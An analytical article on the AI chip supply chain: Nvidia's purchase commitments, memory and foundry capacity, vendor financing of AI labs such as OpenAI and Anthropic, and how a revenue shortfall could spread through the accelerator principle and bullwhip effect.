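A memory maker that builds a factory for AI customers takes a large risk, because memory prices rise and fall sharply. HBM makers have usually agreed on prices and volumes with their customers about a year ahead. By December 2025, Micron had settled both for all of its 2026 HBM output, and SK Hynix had also sold out for 2026. Nvidia's new agreements extend much further into the future, which gives memory makers more reason to invest in new factories.

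Moving production to HBM also makes other memory scarcer and tends to raise its price, which makes servers more expensive for cloud companies. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of DDR5, the standard memory in computers. If makers shifted production back, each unit of HBM given up would free enough capacity for about three units of ordinary memory. That could keep their factories busy, but probably only at much lower prices. Long contracts protect them against both low prices and idle machines.

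Foundries depend less on such contracts. TSMC plans capacity years ahead from its customers' forecasts, and it can move capacity between customers that use the same generation of manufacturing. It can also ask for deposits, as foundries often did in the 2021 shortage. Its best protection is having many customers. AI chips made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, and most of the rest came from chips for phones, computers and other products.

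TSMC also checks demand with the cloud companies that use its customers' chips. On its results call in January 2026, chief executive C. C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about the size of the investment, since a mistake would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent several months talking to cloud companies as well as to TSMC's own customers, the chip designers. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he looked at their finances and concluded that they were very rich.

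Talking directly to cloud companies allowed Wei to test Nvidia's forecast and could reveal whether several chip designers were counting on the same sale. But cloud companies want TSMC to build plenty of capacity, so they have little reason to understate their needs. Rising capex has since greatly reduced their free cash flow. They can still pay, but they now rely more on outside investors.

### New factories and machines

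TSMC and the memory makers cannot respond to an order for extra chips by building a factory, because the factory would open long after the customer needed the chips. They have to decide now how much capacity the industry will need in two or three years. The main plans announced between November 2025 and January 2026 were:

| Company | Plan | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Capex of $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025 | Most of the new supply in 2028 and 2029 |
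| Micron | Capex of about $20 billion in the year to August 2026, up from $13.8 billion | First wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix | A packaging plant in Cheongju, South Korea, costing 19 trillion won (about $13 billion) | Completion at the end of 2027 |
| Samsung | Resumed construction of a fifth factory at Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Operation in 2028 |

Wei told investors that TSMC's 2026 capex would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, about as fast as its capex, so capex would not take up a much larger share of revenue than before. By comparison, Nvidia's commitments grew more than six times as fast as its quarterly revenue in the year to October.

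All of these plans came before Nvidia's commitments jumped by $160 billion in one quarter. The longer contracts probably made it easier for memory makers to justify further expansion, and Nvidia is paying for some manufacturing facilities. If demand falls short, the new factories could open in a weak market.

Equipment makers are one step further from end users than foundries and memory makers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost more than €200 million each. It received €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, up from €5.4 billion in the quarter before. Such swings are common because chip factories buy most of their machines to add capacity.

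If a foundry that can process 100,000 wafers a month expands by 30%, it needs machines for another 30,000. If it expands by only 15% the following year, it needs machines for 19,500 more, so its equipment orders fall by 35% even though it is making more chips than ever. The real fall is smaller because foundries also buy machines for replacements and upgrades. Memory makers and foundries can soften the effect by delaying installing machines in a finished building, just as cloud companies delay filling their data centres with servers.

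### Custom chips

The hyperscalers' own chips depend on many of the same factories as Nvidia's. Google plans the overall design of its TPU, and Broadcom helps turn that design into a chip a foundry can make, supplies some of the circuits and arranges production. Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, does much of the design work on Trainium. TSMC manufactures both chips, and both use HBM from the same few suppliers as Nvidia's, so their lead times are similar. Google would have to secure memory in early 2027 for many of the TPUs it wanted at the end of that year.

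Nvidia seems to have lost a little market share to custom chips, although the evidence is indirect. Its hyperscale revenue equaled about 31% of the four largest hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2025 and 29% a year later. This is a rough measure, and the fall could also be due to more spending on buildings.

A shift from Nvidia to custom chips has very different effects on Nvidia and its suppliers. Suppose that a cloud company has $100 million to spend. Nvidia, with a 75% gross margin, would pass on about $25 million to its suppliers. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a custom-chip designer has a margin of 50% and that its chips do as much work per dollar of manufacturing cost as Nvidia's:

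| What the cloud company buys | Its spending | Nvidia's revenue | Revenue of TSMC, memory makers and other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | $100 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| Custom chips with the same total computing power | $50 million | None | $25 million |
| Custom chips with the whole budget | $100 million | None | $50 million |

Nvidia loses the sale in both custom cases, while its suppliers do at least as well as before. The cloud company's real saving is probably smaller, because it must pay for its own design team and software. Nvidia also argues that its chips do more work per dollar and per unit of electricity. If custom chips needed more silicon for the same work, TSMC would sell even more wafers.

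Manufacturing capacity limits how fast such a shift could happen. Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's large orders leave its rivals short of production capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. A cloud company that wants more custom chips may therefore have to keep buying Nvidia's until its own supplier can get enough wafers, memory and packaging. Nvidia's purchase commitments would then protect its sales as well as its supply.

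If customers moved away from Nvidia, the same commitments would leave it owing money for parts it could not sell. TSMC could offer much of the unused wafer and packaging capacity to Broadcom, Amazon or AMD. Memory makers could also offer other buyers the production they had not yet begun, particularly during a shortage. If AI spending fell generally, suppliers would find it much harder to do this, because Google and Amazon would also be cutting their orders for custom chips.

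## When chip makers finance their own customers

Nvidia can meet its $390 billion of supply commitments only if its customers have the money to buy what its suppliers make. Some of that money now comes from Nvidia. A company that invests in its own customers, lends to them or guarantees their debts provides vendor financing. Car makers do this routinely through their lending arms, and telecom equipment makers did it before the crash of the early 2000s, when many of their borrowers failed.

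The simplest form of customer financing is extra time to pay. Nvidia's customers usually pay shortly after delivery, but the company gives some financially strong buyers 90 days to a year for large data-centre projects. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia reported that customers owed it $63.1 billion, up 64% since January. Quarterly revenue rose about 41% over the same period. If the amount owed had grown only as fast as revenue, customers would have owed about $9 billion less, though deliveries late in the quarter may explain some of the difference.

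### Stakes, warrants and guarantees

Nvidia's best-known stakes are in OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never completed that plan, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round. In November 2025 Nvidia had also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised at the same time to rent $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft.

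Nvidia does not publish what it has paid each lab. It spent $42.4 billion on shares of all kinds in the six months to July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Some of that probably went to suppliers, since Nvidia has also bought into makers of optical components. In the same six months, it added $31.0 billion of new investments to its holdings of mostly private companies, which then included both labs, so the two labs together cannot have received much more than that in the period.

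AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, has financed customers with its own shares. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it installs the chips, starting with the first gigawatt, and the last stage also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. AMD gave Meta a similar warrant in February 2026.

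A warrant costs AMD no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company. Under American accounting rules, AMD must also subtract the warrant's value on the grant date from the revenue it reports on the chips. Nvidia doesn't have to reduce its revenue when it buys a stake in a lab at a fair price, because it receives an asset in return.

Nvidia can also help a customer by promising to buy any computing capacity the customer does not sell to others. In September 2025 it agreed to do this for CoreWeave until April 2032, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Suppose a neocloud has capacity worth $100 million a year under such an agreement. If customers take $70 million of it, Nvidia pays for the other $30 million.

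Such a promise can increase chip orders long before Nvidia pays anything, because lenders see Nvidia as a reliable tenant. If the promise lowered a neocloud's interest rate from 10% to 6%, the chip order in the earlier loan example would grow by about a third.

Cloud companies finance labs too, and they get the money back more directly, as rent. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion by September 2025, and the next month OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its computing. The table separates what the main investors announced from what they have paid:

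| Investor and lab | Announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion | Not published |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Not published |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13 billion | $11.6 billion by September 2025 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | Not published; $15 billion was due first, the rest on conditions |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion by 2024, then up to $25 billion in April 2026 | About $18 billion |
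| Google in Anthropic | Up to $40 billion in April 2026 | About $20 billion |

The last two payments are estimates, made by subtracting the sums that Anthropic still expected from Amazon and Google in the autumn. With the $5 billion or less that Microsoft agreed to invest, the three cloud companies have put roughly $43 billion into Anthropic under these deals. Second Order puts the minimum that Anthropic must pay the same three companies at $278.5 billion, more than six times as much. Most of that will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

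### What Nvidia has promised its customers

According to Shilov, Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in October 2026. Subtracting the $390 billion of supply commitments leaves about $150 billion, but this remainder is a poor measure of what Nvidia has promised its customers.

There is no official breakdown for October yet. Nvidia said in November that it would file its full quarterly report in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic (2026), *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), but it then missed the deadline (Combs (2026), *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*). The company had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and it says its auditor's earlier approval of those controls no longer holds (Dina (2026), *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). Its July figures are the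 latest detailed ones, though these problems are a reason for some caution about them too.

In July, Nvidia had $143 billion of commitments besides those to suppliers, not counting guarantees. Of this, $62 billion was for its own use: cloud computing for its researchers, data centres for its engineers, and equipment. The other $81 billion supported customers and other partners:

| Commitment, July 2026 | To January 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 | Fiscal 2030–31 | Later | Total |
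|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies | $18 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | None | $25 billion |
| Promises to buy unused capacity from AI clouds | None | $6 billion | $8 billion | $13 billion | $9 billion | $36 billion |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass to others | None | None | $1 billion | $2 billion | $17 billion | $20 billion |
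| Total | $18 billion | $9 billion | $11 billion | $17 billion | $26 billion | $81 billion |

Nvidia also guaranteed $108.5 billion, which it pays only if customers default. This brought its support for customers and partners to about $190 billion. Everything together, including supplies, came to the total of about $530 billion that Tom's Hardware reported in August. On the same basis, the October total would be about $640 billion even if only the supply commitments had grown. Shilov's $540 billion therefore probably leaves out the guarantees, and much of the remaining $150 billion is probably Nvidia's own spending.

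Almost all of the guarantees concern one site in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is to build data centres for OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments there. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in fiscal 2029. Each guarantee starts with its lease and shrinks over the lease's 20 years. It ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia carries the risk while lenders have doubts about OpenAI. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively.

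Nvidia's other $3.5 billion of guarantees cover data-centre leases signed by AI clouds, which have set aside $712 million to protect it.

Nvidia faces a different risk on the leases it expects to pass on. It signed them itself, for about fifteen years, so it will owe the rent if nobody takes them over.

### Following $10 billion around the chain

Suppose that a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on computing from a cloud company at $2 billion a year for five years. To supply the computing, the cloud company buys $6 billion of chips at the start and spends $0.5 billion a year on power, buildings and staff. The chip maker has a gross margin of 75%. (The numbers are illustrative, and leave out tax, interest and the chip maker's other costs.)

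| Step | Cash | What the accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker invests in the lab | $10 billion from chip maker to lab | No revenue or profit; the chip maker records a stake worth $10 billion |
| The cloud company buys chips | $6 billion from cloud company to chip maker, which pays its suppliers $1.5 billion | Chip maker: $6 billion of revenue and $4.5 billion of gross profit at once |
| The lab rents computing | $2 billion a year from lab to cloud company | Cloud company: $2 billion of revenue and, after $1.2 billion of depreciation, $0.3 billion of profit a year |

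If users pay the lab enough to cover its costs, the stake keeps its value and the chip maker has made $4.5 billion. If users never come, the results after five years are very different:

| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $6 billion | −$5.5 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| Lab | None | −$10 billion | None |
| Cloud company | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

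The chip maker earned $4.5 billion on the chips and lost its $10 billion stake. The lab's loss is the same $10 billion, so adding the two losses would count it twice. The chip maker would report its profit in the first year but might not write off the stake until several years later. Until then, its accounts would show strong sales and a valuable investment.

The cloud company is safe here only because the lab spent all its money on rent. If the lab instead spent $6 billion on salaries and other costs, it would run out of money after two years. The cloud company would have received $4 billion and spent $7 billion, and it would need to find another customer for the chips.

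Chip makers rarely provide all of a lab's money. Let *s* be the chip maker's share of the funding, *c* the fraction of the funding that reaches it as chip sales, and *m* its gross margin. If the lab fails after spending everything, the chip maker's result per dollar of total funding is

*m* × *c* − *s*

In the example, *m* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.6, so the chip maker breaks even if it supplied 45% of the money. Nvidia supplied about 27% of OpenAI's $110 billion round, so on these assumptions it would profit even if its stake became worthless, and the other investors would bear the loss. But OpenAI also uses chips from AMD and others, and spends money on things besides computing. If only 30% of the round reached Nvidia, the break-even share would be 22.5%, and Nvidia would lose money if its stake became worthless.

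### How much of Nvidia's sales depend on its own money

Nvidia argues that these sums are small next to its sales and that its customers have real demand. "Our risk is limited," Colette Kress told investors in August 2026, according to Fortune. She expected AI labs to provide about a quarter of the company's business the following year, and argued that other customers could use the same systems if one lab changed its plans.

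Critics see Nvidia as paying for its own growth. In *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Colliander (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's commitments had grown fortyfold in three years while it was financing its own customers, and that its auditor had singled out the commitments as the hardest judgement in the audit. However, most of the commitments are to suppliers, so their growth is weak evidence about vendor financing.

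The formula's *c* gives a way to estimate how much of Nvidia's sales its money could support. Its data-centre revenue in the six months to July 2026 was $164.3 billion:

| Share of the $31.0 billion in new stakes that came back as chip sales | Sales supported | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $31.0 billion | 19% |
| 60% | $18.6 billion | 11% |
| 30% | $9.3 billion | 6% |

Even the lowest of these estimates is probably too high for Anthropic, which was paying for its computing from revenue. They fit OpenAI better because it relied more on investors. On this evidence, Nvidia's own investments probably supported less than a tenth of its sales in those six months, and most of its growth had other causes.

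The promises to buy unused capacity add a little more. If AI clouds spent 60% of the $36 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would receive about $22 billion, or 5% of its annual data-centre revenue at the October quarter's rate.

Nvidia's investments may also attract money from other investors. If OpenAI could not have raised its $110 billion without Nvidia, and spent 60% of the whole round on Nvidia's chips, the sales would be $66 billion, or about 15% of a year's revenue at the same rate. That assumption is extreme, because Amazon and SoftBank had their own reasons to invest. Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. If labs accounted for a quarter of that, they would spend about $185 billion, while Nvidia's remaining investment commitments to January 2028 are only $21 billion. Labs will have to find most of the money elsewhere, so Nvidia's sales depend more on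 users and outside investors than on its own money.

The Ohio guarantee could support far larger sales. In August 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that Nvidia earned about $35 billion from each gigawatt of AI data centres. At that rate the Ohio site would need almost $150 billion of Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI or its suppliers bought them over three years, the purchases would add about $50 billion a year to Nvidia's sales, or 12% of the October quarter's annual rate.

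### Losses that arrive together

Kress's argument that other customers could take over the systems is reasonable if one lab fails while the rest of the industry is short of computing capacity. It is much weaker if demand falls everywhere, because that would reduce Nvidia's sales, the value of its stakes and the number of customers willing to rent its partners' unused systems.

Nvidia's profits already depend partly on the value of its stakes in other companies. In July it held about $99 billion of shares and stakes, almost a third of its total assets, up from $40 billion in January. Gains on these holdings made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its pre-tax profit in the first half of the fiscal year. In the October quarter its operating income rose 22% from the previous quarter, but its net income rose only 9%. If its tax rate stayed the same, its income from investments and interest fell from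 $7.8 billion to about $1 billion.

Nvidia could absorb a large loss on this financing as long as its sales held up. If its stakes lost half their value and it had to pay in full for all the unused capacity due by January 2029, the cost would be about $64 billion, less than the $77.5 billion it earned from operations in the October quarter. It could also save cash by buying back fewer shares. In the first half of the year, it spent $39.0 billion on buybacks and borrowed $25 billion.

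A loss on the Ohio guarantee would be harder for Nvidia to absorb. At the 71–72% gross margin that Nvidia forecasts, $150 billion of systems would bring in about $106 billion of gross profit, roughly the same as the $105 billion it could owe if OpenAI defaulted. Nvidia would record the profit as it delivered the systems but would carry the risk for up to 20 years after each phase opened.

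## How a revenue shortfall would travel down the chain

AI companies have planned for revenue that grows very quickly, so a shortfall could begin while revenue was still rising. If the companies expect their revenue to double in a year but it grows by only 50%, by the end of the year they will be taking in 25% less than they planned.

How far a revenue shortfall spreads depends on what protection each company has. The table gives the most likely order of events, with rough durations estimated from the contracts, cash and lead times of late 2026.

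| Step | What delays or absorbs it | Roughly how long that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Users spend less than planned | Very little, since most business customers pay according to use | Weeks |
| Labs end short-term rentals, raise money and renegotiate | Cash, and minimum payments that protect the cloud companies | Months for short-term rentals, years for long contracts |
| Rental prices fall | Customers who are waiting for capacity | Months, or over a year if the waiting list is long |
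| Neoclouds lose access to credit | Contracts they have already signed | Years for existing loans, weeks for new ones |
| Hyperscalers trim server orders | Other tenants, their own products and profits from older businesses | Two to four quarters |
| Chip designers hold excess supply | Orders that customers have already placed | Two or three quarters |
| Foundries and memory makers cut investment | Nvidia's purchase commitments and other customers | A year or more, but less for orders of new machines |

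### From users to rental prices

User spending can slow suddenly. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that monthly spending on large AI models grew 8% in November, after growing 40% in October. Token use rose 79%, but the average price per token fell 39%. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and the average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models. Still, a lab expecting another month like October would have fallen far short of its plan.

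If Anthropic's annualised revenue of $67.8 billion doubled at a steady pace over four quarters, the company would take in about $107 billion in that time. If revenue grew by 50%, it would take in about $88 billion. Its contracted commitments for the year and its other costs come to about $94 billion, so the slower growth would turn a $13 billion surplus into a $6 billion deficit. Anthropic could easily cover that deficit from its cash and pay its suppliers everything it owed them.

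The lab would still change its plans at once. It would probably let short-term rentals lapse and sign no new contracts. It might sell more shares, or ask a cloud company to deliver capacity later than agreed. A cloud company with other customers waiting would have little reason to refuse.

When labs give up chips that no other customer is waiting for, those chips go to the hourly market, which is small because most chips are on long contracts. If 10 of every 100 chips are available by the hour and the labs hand back another three, the hourly supply grows by 30% with no change in the total number of chips, and owners have to cut prices to rent out the extra ones. Hourly prices can therefore fall a long way after a modest drop in the labs' needs.

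Hourly prices are also hard to interpret. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late 2026. Yet in the last week of November the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 4.7% to $9.52, while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The older H100 and H200 also rose in price. Advertised prices can differ greatly from what customers pay. In mid-October providers advertised the H100 at a median of $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

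### From rental prices to server orders

When rent falls, a neocloud's income after running costs falls by a larger percentage, because those costs stay roughly the same. In the earlier loan example, $100 million of servers earned $30 million a year after running costs. Suppose this was $40 million of rent minus $10 million of costs. If rent falls by 25%, income drops by a third to $20 million, which is less than the yearly loan payment of $23.1 million.

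A neocloud with a four-year contract would not have this problem until the contract ended, but a 25% fall in rent would reduce how much it could borrow for its next purchase. If lenders still wanted income of 1.3 times the loan payment and charged 10% interest, they would lend about $49 million for each $100 million of servers, instead of $73 million. A neocloud with $20 million of its own could then buy $39 million of servers instead of $74 million, a cut of almost half.

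If neoclouds failed, their lenders could seize their chips and resell them. That would further reduce sales of new chips, because other companies could buy the used ones instead.

Hyperscalers would react later because they have more ways to keep their machines in use. They can rent spare machines to other customers, move their own products onto them, or stop renting from neoclouds. If Microsoft let its neocloud contracts lapse, for example, it could keep its own data centres full for longer, and the neoclouds would bear more of the shortfall.

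Most hyperscalers revise their spending plans every quarter, but suppliers have already made much of what they will deliver over the next two quarters. A hyperscaler that saw its waiting list shrink in the spring would probably trim its orders in the summer, and Nvidia's revenue would weaken around the end of the year. Including the earlier steps, chip sales would fall roughly one to two years after user spending slowed.

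### From server orders to factories

Nvidia would keep receiving parts after its customers reduced their orders. If its revenue grew by 30% in fiscal 2028 instead of the 75% it forecasts, it would need about $54 billion less in parts and manufacturing. That is about 14% of its supply commitments and well over the $31.6 billion of inventory it held in July. Nvidia could postpone some deliveries but would have to store or write off some of the rest.

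Foundries and memory makers would be paid for firm orders, but they would have less reason to expand. They would probably cancel or delay orders for machines first, because a half-finished building is harder to abandon. Equipment makers could therefore lose orders while chip factories were still busy.

Financial markets could shorten this sequence. Lenders and shareholders hear about slower AI spending as soon as the labs' suppliers do, and can react without waiting for a contract to end. If lenders to neoclouds became worried after one weak quarter, chip orders could fall within months, before any lab had given up machines. A large enough waiting list would lengthen the sequence, and a small shortfall might never reach the chip makers.

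### The accelerator principle

Chip orders can fall much further than user spending because customers buy chips mainly to expand. Let *F* be the installed fleet at the start of a year, *g* the growth that customers need during the year, and *r* the share of the fleet that wears out or becomes obsolete. By the end of the year customers need (1 + *g*)*F*. They still have (1 − *r*)*F* of the old fleet, so they must buy the difference:

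purchases = (1 + *g*)*F* − (1 − *r*)*F* = (*g* + *r*)*F*

If a fleet has 100 chips and 20% are replaced each year, growing it by 100% in a year means buying 120 chips, while growing it by 50% means buying 70. Purchases are 42% lower in the slower case, even though the fleet and the revenue it supports both grow by half. *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (Clark, 1917) gave an early account of this effect, known as the accelerator principle.

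The 42% compares two outcomes for the same year, so it measures a shortfall against a plan. When growth slows from one year to the next, the fleet is also larger each year, which softens the fall at first. The next table assumes that the fleet grows in line with user spending. It also includes a foundry that makes only these chips, starts with enough machines to make 80 a year, and replaces a tenth of its machines annually.

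| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in user spending | 100% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Fleet at the start of the year | 100 | 200 | 300 | 360 |
| Chips bought | 120 | 140 | 120 | 72 |
| Foundry machines bought (in chips of yearly capacity) | 48 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

In year 3, users spend 20% more than the year before, but chip purchases fall by 14%. In year 4, user spending holds steady and chip purchases fall by another 40%. The foundry's machine orders fall by a third in year 2, while chip sales are still rising, and stop in year 3. RAND, a research organisation, described the same problem in the American machine tool industry in 1989, saying that toolmakers suffer "a double dose of the accelerator principle" because their customers use machine tools to make other investment goods.

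Equipment makers would do better than this in practice, because real foundries also make other products and upgrade their machines. But the swings can still be large. Anderson, Fine and colleagues (1995), in *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain*, found that American machine tool orders could change by more than 50% from one year to the next, although the economy usually grew or shrank by only 2% or 3%. Customers stopped buying as soon as they expected a recession and didn't start again until the recovery was well under way.

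American machine-tool makers used to keep a long list of unfilled orders to carry them through recessions. This backfired in the 1970s and 1980s, when foreign competitors offered faster delivery. A waiting list for Nvidia's chips carries a similar risk if customers can get custom chips sooner.

Chip sales can also stop growing without any fall in AI use. If customers kept buying 120 units a year, the fleet in the example would grow from 100 to 200, 280 and 344, and eventually level off at 600, when all 120 new units would go to replacing the fifth of the fleet retired each year. The fleet would grow by 100% in the first year, 40% in the second and 23% in the third. After a year in which the fleet doubles, it must grow by at least 40% the next year to keep chip sales from falling.

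The formula also shows how sensitive chip orders are to a forecasting error. If customers need a fleet some percentage smaller than they planned, their purchases fall by that percentage multiplied by

(1 + *g*) / (*g* + *r*)

where *g* is the planned growth. With 20% replacement, a fleet 10% below plan has these effects:

| Planned growth of the fleet | Planned purchases | Purchases if the fleet is 10% below plan | Fall |
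|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 100 | 17% |
| 40% | 60 | 46 | 23% |
| 20% | 40 | 28 | 30% |
| 0% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Overestimating demand by the same amount does more damage as the industry matures, because more of each order replaces old chips, and customers can skip those purchases. If they needed 20% fewer chips than they had, they would buy none that year.

### Testing the assumptions

The four-year example assumes that each dollar of user spending needs a fixed amount of computing, that customers can buy all the chips they want, that a constant share of the fleet needs replacing, and that chip prices stay the same. None of these holds exactly, and changing them one at a time gives quite different results:

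| Change to the example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 140 | 120 | 72 |
| Each dollar of spending needs 10% less computing every year | 100 | 99 | 68 | 26 |
| Suppliers can make only 90 units in year 1 and 130 in year 2 | 90 | 130 | 147 | 72 |
| Every chip lasts exactly five years | 120 | 120 | 80 | 20 |
| The price of computing power falls 20% a year (figures show chip makers' revenue) | 120 | 112 | 77 | 37 |

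The amount of computing behind each dollar of revenue can rise or fall. Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue in a year, which suggests that labs can grow with far fewer extra chips than the example implies. But in November's figures, tokens grew so much faster than spending that each dollar bought about 66% more of them. If the chip time per token had stayed the same, labs would have needed 66% more chips for each dollar they earned, though some of the extra tokens probably came from smaller models that use less chip time. Labs also use most of their computing for research, which depends on their budgets and not directly on what users buy.

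A chip shortage delays the fall in purchases and makes it steeper. In the third row of the table, customers are short of chips for the first two years. They catch up in year 3, so purchases rise to 147 even though growth in user spending has slowed to 20%. Purchases then drop by 51% in one year. Chip makers would see no warning in their sales, because they would have been selling everything they could make. In late 2026 many cloud companies were still short of chips, so weaker demand would first shorten the queue for chips.

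The example also assumes that owners replace a fifth of the whole fleet each year, but a fleet that has grown quickly contains few old chips. If every chip lasted exactly five years and the original 100 were evenly spread in age, only 20 would need replacing in each of the first five years. Purchases would then be 20 in year 4 and jump back to 120 in year 6, when the chips bought in year 1 wore out. Owners can blur this pattern by retiring chips early or keeping them longer, and in a weak market most would probably keep them longer.

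Chip makers' revenue depends on prices as well as on how much computing they sell. If computing power became 20% cheaper every year, revenue would peak in the first year, even though customers bought the most computing in the second. Nvidia sells its chips for about four times what it spends on parts and manufacturing, so it could halve its prices and still make a profit on each chip. Customers could then buy twice as much computing with the same money, but whether they would want that much depends on how much AI use grows when prices fall. In 2026, however, servers were becoming more expensive.

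### The bullwhip effect

The accelerator principle works even if everyone forecasts correctly, and mistakes and caution can make orders swing further. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) examines why orders to a supplier often vary more than the buyer's own sales, and why the variation tends to grow with each step away from the final customer. This is called the bullwhip effect, because a small flick of the wrist produces a much larger movement at the end of a whip. At Procter & Gamble, orders for nappies varied much more than parents' purchases could explain. Hewlett-Packard saw larger swings in orders to its chip division than in orders for its printers.

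Lee and colleagues showed that sensible companies can cause the effect without making any mistake. They identified four causes.

**Updating forecasts.** A company that sells less than expected lowers its forecast. It then orders less to replace what it sold, and less again because it now wants a smaller stock. In their model, each period's demand depends partly on the last one, with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. The best order after demand moves from *D₀* to *D₁* is

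order = *D₁* + *k* × (*D₁* − *D₀*), where *k* = ρ(1 − ρ^(*v*+1)) / (1 − ρ)

and *v* is the lead time in periods. Suppose that demand has been steady at 100 and drops to 90, with ρ = 0.8. With no lead time, *k* is 0.8 and the company orders 82. With a lead time of three periods, *k* is about 2.4 and it orders only 66. A 10% fall in sales has become a 34% fall in orders, because the company must allow for weaker demand over the whole time it waits for delivery. AI chips take eight to ten months to make, so Nvidia's suppliers are exposed to this effect.

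**Rationing.** When a product is scarce and the supplier shares it out in proportion to orders, customers order more than they need. Suppose two cloud companies each need 60 chips and the supplier can make 80. If both order 60, each gets 40. If one orders 90, it gets 48 and the other gets 32. The other company then has a reason to order 90 too. If it does, each gets 40 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 180 chips when the real need is 120. Once supply catches up, orders drop by a third without any change in AI use. Lee and colleagues noted that customers inflate their orders this way only when demand is rising, and that such orders can be worse than no information about real demand.

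Companies often batch their needs into one large order, which leaves gaps between orders. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Cloud companies do something similar when they equip a whole data centre at once.

Customers buy extra when a product is cheap and then buy nothing while they use it up. AI chips seldom go on sale, but a cloud company that expects memory to become more expensive has a reason to order servers early, which would reduce its later orders.

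In AI chips, rationing is probably the most serious of these. The chips have been scarce for years, and a lab that needs capacity can ask several cloud companies for it, so each may include the same lab in its forecast. Nvidia then bases its purchases partly on those forecasts, which customers can make for free. Deposits and binding orders reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues described a contract used by computer companies under which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then take what it ordered. Suppliers can also allocate scarce products by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that customers gain nothing by inflating their orders.

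### How large the swings could be

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, measured how much forecasting and lead times contribute. A related chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, sets out the calculation. A company forecasts demand as the average of the last *p* periods and keeps enough on order to cover a lead time of *L* periods. Each period, it orders what it has just sold, plus *L* times the change in its forecast. The forecast changes because the newest figure enters the average and the oldest leaves it, so

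order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × newest demand − (*L*/*p*) × oldest demand

If demand in one period has no connection with demand in another, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This ratio of order variance to demand variance is a minimum, since a company that also adjusts its safety stock will vary its orders more. With a lead time of four quarters and a four-quarter average, the ratio is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Variance is measured in squared units, so a typical swing in orders is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as a typical swing in demand. Either averaging over eight quarters or halving the lead time would cut the ratio to 2.5. Similarly, in simulations by Anderson and colleagues, machine-tool customers who looked further ahead when forecasting their needs passed on less of their own volatility.

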